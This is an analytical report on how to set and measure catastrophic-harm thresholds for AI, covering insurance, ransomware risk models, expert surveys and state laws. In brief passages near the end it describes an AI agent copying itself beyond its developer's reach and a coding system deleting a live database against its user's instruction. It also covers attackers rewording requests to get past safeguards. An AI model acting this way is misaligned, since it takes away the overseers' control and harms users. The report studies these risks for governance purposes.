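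The centre plans to open a US version in 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026). It planned to raise money from members that include insurers, so its independence will come under more pressure if large payments start to depend on its ratings. Lewis says that neither insurers nor the government will influence the assessments.

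### How insurers treat losses from AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so an insurer that covered a company's mistakes generally also covered its software's errors. That began to change in January 2026, when ISO, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US market, made new exclusions available for general liability insurance. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, code or other content. Each insurer decides whether to add these exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which applies to nearly any use, deployment or development of AI.

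These exclusions have no severity threshold, so they apply equally to a chatbot's defamatory sentence and a model's part in a mass poisoning. They also lead to disputes about cause, which a measured trigger is supposed to avoid. Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to write its allergy labels and a customer dies after eating a mislabelled dish. The insurer would blame the chatbot, and the restaurant's lawyers might reply that the cook had changed the recipe without telling anyone.

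As with cyber, insurers' underlying worry about AI is that many losses will occur together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused together by one developer's mistake. This fear is reasonable because thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. But excluding all AI losses is a crude response, since it also removes cover for the ordinary, unconnected mistakes that insurers are good at handling.

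Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and the start-ups Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) entered the market in 2025. Several of these policies pay out based on the model's measured performance. For example, a lender might buy a model sold as reading documents with 95 percent accuracy, along with a policy on it. The policy would cover the lender's losses if accuracy fell below 90 percent, and neither side would have to explain why it fell.

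This works well for a faulty product, but it measures the model's performance, not the harm the model causes. A model that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would be performing well. The amounts insured are also small. AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million, a twentieth of California's threshold for property losses.

No insurer is publicly known to have written a trigger based on the total losses from an AI disaster. For cyberattacks, insurers might not need a new trigger. The Cyber Monitoring Centre's grid applies equally whether a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent carried out the attack, so the Centre could already use it to rate an AI agent's attack in Britain. An insurer could then cover losses from AI cyberattacks up to Category 4 and exclude losses from those above it, which would serve its customers much better than excluding AI altogether. For other AI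 losses, such as those from wrong medical doses or bad financial advice, nobody yet adds up the totals as PCS has done for storms since 1949.

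## Can the probability of AI harm be estimated well enough to use these limits?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the danger in advance, whereas insurers can add up losses after a disaster. The aircraft limit of one in a billion per flight hour and the British and Dutch criterion lines work only if someone can estimate how often a harm will happen. The military's severity classes for software and the US Treasury's declarations of terrorism don't require that estimate. If estimates of AI harm are routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000, a regulator could still use severity classes or official declarations, but a probability limit would be far more precise than the estimates used to apply it.

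Since 2024, researchers have made serious attempts to estimate the probability of AI harm, mostly for cybercrime. Their models help show which facts matter and where experts disagree. But the researchers who built the most detailed models advise against using the numbers to make decisions yet.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published the first full treatment of this question. Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compares three kinds of threshold.

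| Threshold | What it limits | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing operations used in training | 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act | Easy to measure, and to forecast before training | Only loosely related to harm | First filter for models that need more scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Automating attacks on well-defended networks | Testable before release | Leaves out who would misuse the model and how well society could defend itself | Main trigger for extra safeguards |
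| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | A cap on the added chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion | Limits the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable | Help in setting capability thresholds, and one consideration in release decisions |

A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit before release, or indirectly, by using the limit to set a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use a certain model in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Analysts expect 20 criminal groups to try each year, so each group's chance of success must stay below about 1 in 20,000. The analysts then ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a group's chance reached that level. Those tasks become the capability threshold, and testers can check whether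 the model is able to complete them without having to estimate any probabilities themselves.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. If it sets the limit before it sees the estimate, it can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A risk limit also leaves developers free to invent cheaper safeguards, although a regulator then needs much more expertise to check their work.

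The strongest objection in their paper is that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate. Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless consequences that its maker can't foresee. They reply that regulators can limit which consequences count, as courts already do when they decide who is liable for an accident. Deciding how much risk is acceptable also requires painful judgments about the value of a life. But companies already make those judgments whenever they release a model, usually without writing them down.

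They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or regulator, or run more tests. It could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too lax based on the risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust that estimate. They would give risk thresholds more weight as estimates improve.

### What developers and regulators use now

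Developers still mostly base their thresholds on capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which draws on a risk-modelling workshop, describes AI thresholds as still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. The phrase identifies a real concern, but an inspector couldn't tell from it how much help is too much.

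The wording of companies' cyber thresholds supports this description. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published policies of three developers. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is worded in terms of risk ("additional expected harm at severe scale") but gives no figure for the harm or its probability. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. No major developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of harm.

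By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The same paper reports that AI developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but don't agree on the baseline. Suppose a criminal group has a 1 percent chance of success without AI, 3 percent with models already on the market, and 4 percent with a new one. The new model adds 3 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 1 compared with existing models. If every developer used existing models as the baseline and set a limit of 2 points, each new release could pass while the total risk kept growing.

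California's law requires developers to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply without stating a probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) overstates the requirement by saying the law obliges developers to specify measurable thresholds of catastrophic risk.

The European Union comes closer with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code calls on signatories to model systemic risks (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*). Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, for example by calling a harm "unlikely" and its impact "high". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they normally define tiers based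 on the model's capabilities. Adding risk estimates to those tiers is optional. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and should go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

The code therefore has the structure of a risk limit but sets no number. That is reasonable for a first set of rules, since a number nobody could check would mainly reward confident guesses. But it means two companies can accept very different risks while both comply.

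### The case for adopting numbers now

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, proposes in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that each developer commit to a "risk tolerance", a level of risk it will not exceed. SaferAI would prefer regulators to set this level through a democratic process, but wants developers to publish their own until that happens. When the framework came out, none had done so explicitly.

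The developer then turns the tolerance into paired indicators, one of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one of control, such as the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards stop. Given the tolerance and the danger score, the developer can use a risk model to work out how good the safeguards must be. In the earlier example, suppose tests indicate that a new model would give each of the 20 groups a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The expected number of attacks is then 0.01 per year, ten times the limit, so the safeguards must stop at least 90 percent of the groups. If they can't, SaferAI wants the developer to pause development.

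The best argument for this approach is that a capability threshold alone can't show whether a safeguard is good enough. A company may promise to add protections once its model can find software flaws, but it can't know whether those protections halve the risk or cut it by 99 percent unless it estimates the risk with and without them. Campos and colleagues warn that without a fixed tolerance, risk can keep rising as each new model's capabilities get a little further ahead of its safeguards.

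They suggest that a developer might begin by describing the harm in words and its probability in numbers. Their example is a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be a very loose limit in practice, since a 10 percent yearly chance makes at least one such event more likely than not within seven years. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how stating a number can open a policy to criticism that it would avoid by saying only "severe harm."

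### One estimate, from assumptions to range

SaferAI has since tried to produce the estimates its framework needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cybercrime, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The most fully described model covers gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

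The expected yearly harm is the number of gangs, times the attacks each attempts, times the chance an attack succeeds, times the damage from each success. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world where AI gives criminals no significant help.

To count the gangs, they started with about 700 "affiliates", who use ransomware supplied by others in return for a share of the proceeds. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right kind, and that 40 percent of those 200 attack companies of this size. Of the gangs that do, they assumed that 40 percent both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of that smaller group get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs.

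They had three conflicting estimates of the number of attempted attacks a year. A gang's working hours suggested 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang would need to stay motivated suggested 400. They chose 200, giving most weight to working hours. They then estimated the chance of completing each step of an attack, assuming the gang had completed the earlier ones.

| Factor, without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
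|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
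| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds technically. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 130 times, and roughly 30 percent of those successes would lead to a ransom payment.

The estimates are very uncertain. With every factor at its low value, the gangs would succeed about once in 12 years, and with every factor at its high value, about 8,500 times a year. The factors are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme together, so Murray and colleagues draw random values for each factor many times and look at the spread of the results. If the factors vary independently, the high end of the plausible range for successful attacks is still roughly 100 times the low end. The range for total harm is wider still, because the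 damage from each attack is also uncertain.

The model can be partly checked against past records. With the most likely values, it gives about 13 technical successes per gang per year. The records suggest roughly three to six per affiliate, but an affiliate could be one person or a whole gang. Murray and colleagues treat it as one person at this point, which would mean 30 or more successes per gang, but elsewhere they define it as a gang of ten. The model's figure is plausible because it falls between the two readings, but the estimate from the records can change tenfold depending on what "affiliate" means.

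To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers then approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. They showed these nine experts hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests. For each task, the experts estimated how the factors would change if criminals had unrestricted use of an AI that could complete it. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again.

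The experts expected AI to increase the harm, and expected a larger increase from AI that could complete harder tasks. But their average estimate of the increased harm was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual estimates, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. A regulator who used the average would be relying mainly on the most worried experts and the worst cases they could imagine, while one who used the median would largely ignore them.

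The nine models required thousands of estimates, too many for the nine human experts, who covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts. They compared the two groups on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total increase was in some cases more than ten times larger.

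In seven of the nine models, risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. It was lower in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead highly skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages without any change in the threat. Part of the apparent reduction therefore probably came from the method.

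Murray and colleagues therefore recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. This leaves a gap in SaferAI's programme, because its framework would halt development based on estimates that its own researchers don't consider ready. Their more modest claim is that the models' numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. The ransomware table supports this, because anyone who doubts the result can see that the number of gangs is the least certain factor and look for better data on it. A dispute over whether a risk is "high" wouldn't show them what data to look for.

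### From one crime to all cybercrime, and to biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the total cybercrime risk from releasing an AI system, which can't be determined from a risk model of a single crime. They begin with the world's yearly cybercrime losses without AI, add the effects of more attacks and a higher success rate, and adjust for how the developer releases the AI model. The adjustment is higher for a model that anyone can download and modify than for one that only trusted customers can use.

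Their starting figure for worldwide losses is $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. If a new model increased cybercrime by 1 percent, the added harm would be $5 billion using the $500 billion estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. The researchers chose the other inputs as illustrations, so the result demonstrates a method and doesn't estimate the harm from any real model.

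Researchers who think expected harm is the right basis for a threshold found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons, one of the dangers that most concern legislators. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on how fast AI progress speeds up.

### Why sceptics doubt the estimates

Waiting for accidents can't supply the missing data. If catastrophes happen at a steady average rate of one a year, there is still about a 5 percent chance of three years without any. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year, with 95 percent confidence. In general, the highest rate that can't be ruled out at that confidence level is about three divided by the number of years without a catastrophe. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 such years.

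Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of parts, and the ransomware model combines the probabilities of the steps of an attack in the same way. But attackers, unlike aircraft parts, can change their approach and try again after a failure. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped 90 percent of criminal groups brought the risk down to the limit. Suppose instead that they stop 90 percent of attempts, and each group tries ten times, rewording its request each time. If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, about 65 percent of the groups will get the AI model's help, and the risk will be about 6.5 times the limit.

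Rapid change makes estimates outdated. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware gang Cl0p was once known for encrypting and stealing data but now increasingly just steals it, which makes part of a model like theirs obsolete. Each new round of estimates from human experts can take weeks or months. The models of Murray and colleagues also leave out improvements in defence and can't readily handle a crime that doesn't yet exist. If no amateurs attack nuclear fuel plants today, the baseline is zero, and the estimate stays at zero after any percentage increase, even if there is a new threat.

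The incentive to produce low numbers may be harder to fix than any of these problems. The ransomware model has about ten factors. An analyst who lowered each by 20 percent would stay well within most of the experts' ranges, so nobody could easily prove any single figure wrong. Together, though, ten such reductions would cut the estimated risk by almost 90 percent (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps, so that none of them can see how an answer affects the total. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

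Capability thresholds create the same incentive. A company that wants to stay below one can choose easy tests or give the model too little time to complete them. But an outsider with access to the model can repeat a capability test within days, whereas any estimate of the number of criminal gangs in the world depends on judgment.

The sceptics are more convincing about rare, very large harms, where there is little record of the whole event or of some of its steps. Their case is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, which happens often enough for police forces and insurers to count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to SaferAI's cyber models, aims to cover every systemic risk in the EU code, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. It relies on expert judgment because historical data are scarce. The work began with cyber partly because that field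 is easier to quantify, so success there would not show that the method works for the other risks.

### What experts and other industries think

The largest survey on the question found the same mixture of interest and distrust. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports answers from 166 of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and research groups. Respondents rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

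| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk thresholds should not be a strict rule, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

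The respondents thought the estimates were unreliable, but on average they were neutral about whether this ruled out a strict limit. Some presumably thought a poor limit was better than none. Respondents from companies supported basing capability thresholds on risk less than others did, averaging -0.08 compared with 0.70.

The survey is limited as evidence because it included no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and it predates SaferAI's cyber models. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper whose main recommendations it tested. In a public consultation alongside the survey, one of the 45 participants objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

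At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries and people from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and other organisations. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the meeting that shares its title with the 2024 paper, warns readers to "beware the analogy" with older industries. Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new, keeps changing and has many uses, so there are few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

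That reply is partly right. Farmer proposed his line for reactors in 1967, when commercial nuclear power was little more than a decade old. But reactor engineers could already test pumps, valves and pipes separately, and a reactor didn't gain new abilities when its owner updated it. The nuclear example is a better argument for starting risk estimates early than for relying on the first ones.

Older industries don't rely on probabilities alone either. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, compared risk modeling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that must hold whatever the estimates are. In aviation, for example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. They recommend that AI regulators also combine the two. Under their proposal, developers would build the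 risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with set limits.

Fixed guarantees are hard to give for AI because developers can't fully predict what a trained model will do. Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs more research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, AI safety would have to depend more on a probability limit than aviation safety does, and the evidence behind the limit would be much weaker.

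### What evidence would settle the question

An estimate must be more accurate the closer it is to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year and the true risk could be up to 100 times higher or lower than the estimate. An AI system with an estimated risk of 1 in 10 million would meet the limit, because its true risk would be at most 1 in 100,000. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would be inconclusive, because the true risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000. So even a crude model could clear or reject some systems, provided the true risk fell within its stated range.

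Researchers can test whether the ranges contain the true value as often as claimed. Neither Murray and colleagues nor Anterola and colleagues compare their estimates with later events, but many of the quantities in their models can be counted. A team could publish 20 forecasts for the coming year, such as the number of active gangs or the share of break-ins that end in encryption, each with a range meant to contain the answer 90 percent of the time. About 18 of the answers should fall within their ranges. If only 10 did, the forecasters would be badly overconfident, and regulators would have little reason to trust their estimates of rarer events.

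A second team should also estimate the same risk without seeing the first team's work or using its experts. If the two ranges didn't overlap, a developer could pass or fail depending on which team it hired. Anterola and colleagues built on SaferAI's method, so agreement between the two groups' results would not be an independent check.

Researchers need experiments to learn how test scores relate to real crime. They could give some volunteers an AI system and others none, and measure how far each group gets in attacking a realistic practice network. Murray and colleagues would prefer such evidence to expert opinion, but they note that it is expensive and that nobody could run a realistic version for a state's best hackers. Another missing number is how often people stopped by a safeguard come back and eventually succeed, which developers could supply from their own records.

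Good results on all these tests would justify a numerical limit for common kinds of cybercrime, but not for an engineered pandemic, which may never have occurred and could do damage with no obvious upper bound. To justify a limit for pandemics, researchers would have to forecast the earlier steps, such as how many people seek a model's help with a pathogen and how many of them then attempt laboratory work, and check whether those forecasts prove accurate over several years and several generations of models.

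## What should be counted, and where should the number sit?

A regulator with perfect forecasts would still have to decide which harms to count. Suppose a militant group uses an AI agent to attack a chain of American hospitals and demands that the government free the group's jailed leader. The group chooses the target, and the agent runs the attack without supervision. Computers fail in eight hospitals, ambulances turn back, and surgeons postpone operations. Twelve patients die, 30 suffer serious injuries, and the damage comes to $700 million.

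The attack is a catastrophe under the US military standard, which requires one death, and under the aviation test, which requires two. The damage is 140 times the $5 million floor for US terrorism cover, so the Treasury Secretary could certify the attack. The government would then share the cost if insurers had covered enough of the loss. But the attack is below the threshold in California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

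The table compares the schemes by outcome alone, although some would exclude the attack on other grounds. The military standard, for example, covers only accidents, and the FAA leaves out sabotage. In the third column, nine more patients suffer serious injuries. In the last column, those 51 casualties and the $700 million come from two separate attacks of about equal size.

| Scheme | 12 deaths, 30 serious injuries, $700 million | Nine more serious injuries | Same harm from two attacks |
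|---|---|---|---|
| US military standard | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Both catastrophic |
| Aircraft certification | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Both catastrophic |
| British criterion line | Allowed once in 1,200 years | No change | No change overall |
| Dutch orientation value | Allowed once in 144,000 years | No change | Neither counts, with six deaths each |
| US terrorism insurance | Large enough to certify | No change | Both large enough |
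| UK cyber scale, if it happened in Britain | Probably Category 2 | No change | Depends on whether the centre groups them |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Critical harm | Critical harm, if the attacks form a series |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Below the line | Above the line | Both below the line |
| OpenAI's 2025 definition | Far below | Far below | Far below |

Nine broken hips would put the attack over the threshold in the three states but would not change its classification anywhere else. Splitting the harm between two attacks would bring it back below the threshold. The British line works best for the split. Splitting doubles the number of attacks and halves the deaths in each, but the line permits six-death events twice as often as twelve-death ones, so the two changes cancel out.

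Strictly speaking, California's threshold applies to risks, so a lawyer would ask whether the developer could have foreseen an attack this large. The separate duty to report injuries from a loss of control might not apply either, because the agent did what the militants wanted. So the developer might not have to report the 12 deaths.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

A low threshold makes sense when crossing it triggers only a modest response. The military's one-death test and the $5 million floor for terrorism insurance mostly determine which cases get a closer look, whereas OpenAI uses its much higher figures to help decide which dangers to track.

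The schemes also protect populations of very different sizes. An airliner carries a few hundred people, and a gas cloud may reach a few thousand homes, but an AI model could have 500 million users. Several thousand of those users would die on an ordinary day, some after asking the model about their symptoms. If one death were enough to count as a catastrophe, somebody could claim every day that the model had contributed to one.

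This is a good reason to be careful about causation, but a weaker reason to set a high casualty threshold. If investigators can show that an agent disabled a hospital and 12 people died, the model's hundreds of millions of unharmed users don't make those deaths less serious. A regulator also couldn't scale the aviation threshold up in proportion to the number of users, because two deaths on a full 200-seat aircraft are 1 percent of the people on board, and 1 percent of 500 million users is 5 million people.

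Supporters of a high threshold can also point out that other laws already deal with smaller harms. Prosecutors could charge the militants, and the patients' families could sue. A state office with a small staff might miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. California's Office of Emergency Services defended the law on similar grounds, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

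Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the bar is far too high for such a light duty. The text in AGORA supports them that the duty is light. A report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The government will also probably have heard already about any incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Arnold and Llerena would apply a broad definition to light duties and keep the narrow one for burdensome disclosures.

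Their argument is convincing for reporting. It is weaker for the duty to write and publish a safety framework, which costs more and is meant for the gravest dangers. The comparison with older industries also suggests a different complaint about the state laws, which have no general class for serious harm that isn't catastrophic. A military hazard that falls just short of "catastrophic" is still classed as "critical", and an aircraft failure that does so is still "hazardous", with its own limit. Under the state laws, an attack that kills 12 people can be left to ordinary law.

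### Deaths, injuries and money

California counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so an incident that badly breaks 51 people's legs can exceed its threshold, while one that kills exactly 50 people and injures no one else does not. Counting only deaths would avoid this result, but an attack that blinded 1,000 people and killed nobody would then count as zero.

British railway safety statisticians have traditionally used weights instead, with ten major injuries equal to one death. On that scale the hospital attack scores 15 (12 for the deaths and 3 for the injuries), and nine more injuries would raise it to 15.9. That 6 percent increase seems to describe the change much better than a jump from ordinary to catastrophic does. The weights are open to dispute, since some injuries are far worse than others, but it is stranger to give an injury the same weight as a death.

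Even the number of deaths may be uncertain. If about 400 patients die in these hospitals in a normal month, the figure will vary by about 20 by chance, so 12 extra deaths wouldn't stand out in the statistics. Doctors would have to review individual cases to decide whether a delay killed a patient who was already very ill. That review could easily change a count of 42 or 51 casualties, and with it the result under California's law.

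Financial losses raise a similar problem of what to include. Suppose $250 million of the hospitals' loss is for repairing equipment and restoring data, and the other $450 million is for cancelled treatment and overtime. California includes intangible property, so the lost data probably counts, but cancelled treatment may not. The broader wording of the July 2025 draft might have included more of the loss. If every cost tripled, the total would be $2.1 billion, but the property part would be only $750 million, still below the threshold.

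A broader measure such as OpenAI's "economic damage" would include the cancelled treatment and so reflect the cost of an attack more accurately. It is harder to audit, though, because hospitals recover some of the lost income when they perform cancelled operations a month later, and some of it goes to other hospitals. A property figure is too low, but accountants can agree on it more easily.

Any scheme with thresholds for both people and money has an implied exchange rate between them:

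| Scheme | Threshold for people | Threshold for money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re's catastrophe list, 2025 | 20 dead or missing | $136.3 million economic loss | $6.8 million |
| US military standard | 1 death | $10 million | $10 million |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| OpenAI's 2025 definition | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million, at the lowest reading |

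US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the first three rates are at least of a similar size. The ratio affects which kind of disaster reaches a scheme's threshold first. A model that stole $1.1 billion from a large bank would cross California's threshold without hurting anyone, even though the money would have been transferred rather than destroyed.

California also applies its two thresholds separately, so an event must reach one of them in full to count. The hospital attack reaches 84 percent of the threshold for people and 70 percent of the threshold for money, so it doesn't count. If the law added the two percentages, the attack would reach 154 percent and easily qualify. Legislators may prefer separate tests because they are simple. But real disasters usually both hurt people and destroy property, and separate tests understate the severity of those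 disasters the most.

### One incident, one year or one developer

Suppose a popular model tells users with chest pain that they probably have indigestion, and about one of them dies each week, or more than 50 in a year. No incident involved more than one death, so the deaths probably wouldn't meet California's casualty test unless a court treated the flaw itself as the incident. An insurance contract that grouped losses by their originating cause might well combine the deaths.

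A running total for the year, like the one terrorism insurance uses for its $200 million trigger, would include these deaths. But it would mostly reflect how many people use a model. Suppose one model has 500 million users and contributes to the death of one in 10 million of them each year, or 50 people. A rival has 5 million users and contributes to the death of one in a million, or five people. The first model contributes to ten times as many deaths, even though the rival is ten times as dangerous to each user.

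Aircraft regulators chose a rate, the probability per flight hour, which suits a passenger deciding whether it is safe to board. British regulators chose a total for each site, which suits a town next to the site. An AI regulator concerned mainly with harm to society has more reason to use a total, because society bears all of the harm, though a hospital choosing between two models would want the rate.

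The regulator must also decide whether to count harms by model or by developer. If it counted by model, a developer that replaced its model every two months would restart from zero six times a year. Counting by developer prevents that but combines unrelated harms. A developer whose total included 20 overdoses, 20 car crashes and 15 suicides would cross a threshold of 50, but the total wouldn't show which problem to fix first.

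### How much of the harm to attribute to AI

The militants might have attacked the hospitals even without the AI agent. Suppose that with ordinary hacking tools they would have disabled two hospitals instead of eight, and three patients would have died instead of 12. The agent's use would then account for nine additional deaths, and a rule could reasonably count either nine or 12.

California counts the whole harm if the model materially contributed to it. Its exception for publicly available information doesn't count information from other foundation models, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer. The baseline is therefore a world without such models, and new releases don't raise it. But the exception covers only information, so it doesn't apply when an agent carries out an attack itself.

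Counting only the harm a model adds is fairer to developers. It is also more useful before a release, because restricting the model can prevent only that added harm. It is much less practical after a disaster, because investigators in the example would have a list of 12 patients and no way to tell which three would have died without AI.

The required strength of the causal link may matter more than any of the numbers. One of the 12 patients might have died in an ambulance that had to drive 40 minutes further to find an open emergency room. On most readings, the model "materially contributed" to that death. But the first version of Anthropic's policy required a model to cause the devastation directly, and a lawyer could argue that the agent only encrypted some files, which might exclude all 12 deaths. California's reduction of its threshold from 100 people to 50 was a small change by comparison.

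California's definition also depends on the kind of help the model gives. Advice counts only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the militants' own hackers had run the attack and the model had just advised them, the attack would have fallen outside the definition, however many patients died.

Since January 2026, a separate California law, Civil Code section 1714.46, has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law removes that defence but doesn't help establish whether an agent caused nine deaths or 12.

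### Harms that are hard to count

Cigarettes kill about 480,000 Americans a year, but no single "smoking incident" has ever killed 50 people. AI could do harm in the same way. If a model's poor medical advice raised the yearly risk of death for each of 100 million users by one in a million, 100 more of them would die each year. Around 800,000 of them might die in a normal year, so the extra deaths would be too few to notice in the total, and no coroner would have a reason to connect them. Drug regulators look for problems like this without waiting for a disaster. They collect reports of side effects from many patients and check whether a particular effect is unusually common.

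Damage to institutions is also hard to count because its cost in dollars can be small even when the harm is serious. California's 2021 recall election cost about $200 million. If AI agents corrupted the voter rolls so badly that the state had to rerun an election, the rerun would cost around a fifth of the $1 billion threshold, possibly without anyone being hurt. Most people would consider a stolen or abandoned election far worse than a $1.1 billion bank theft. The military standard and the aviation classes don't help here because they weren't designed for harms to a government or a court.

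Loss of control may cause no immediate harm. An agent could copy itself to a computer its developer can't reach and then do nothing for a month. No one would have died and nothing would have been damaged, but the developer could no longer stop whatever the agent did next. California's definition would cover the escape only if there were also a material risk of mass casualties or huge losses.

People don't agree on what loss of control means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two leading definitions. The EU's code of practice refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, by an international panel of experts, requires that humans have no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's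 live database after its user had told it to change nothing. That is arguably loss of control under the EU's definition, but not under the report's, because the user could easily stop the system.

### Scales for grading AI incidents

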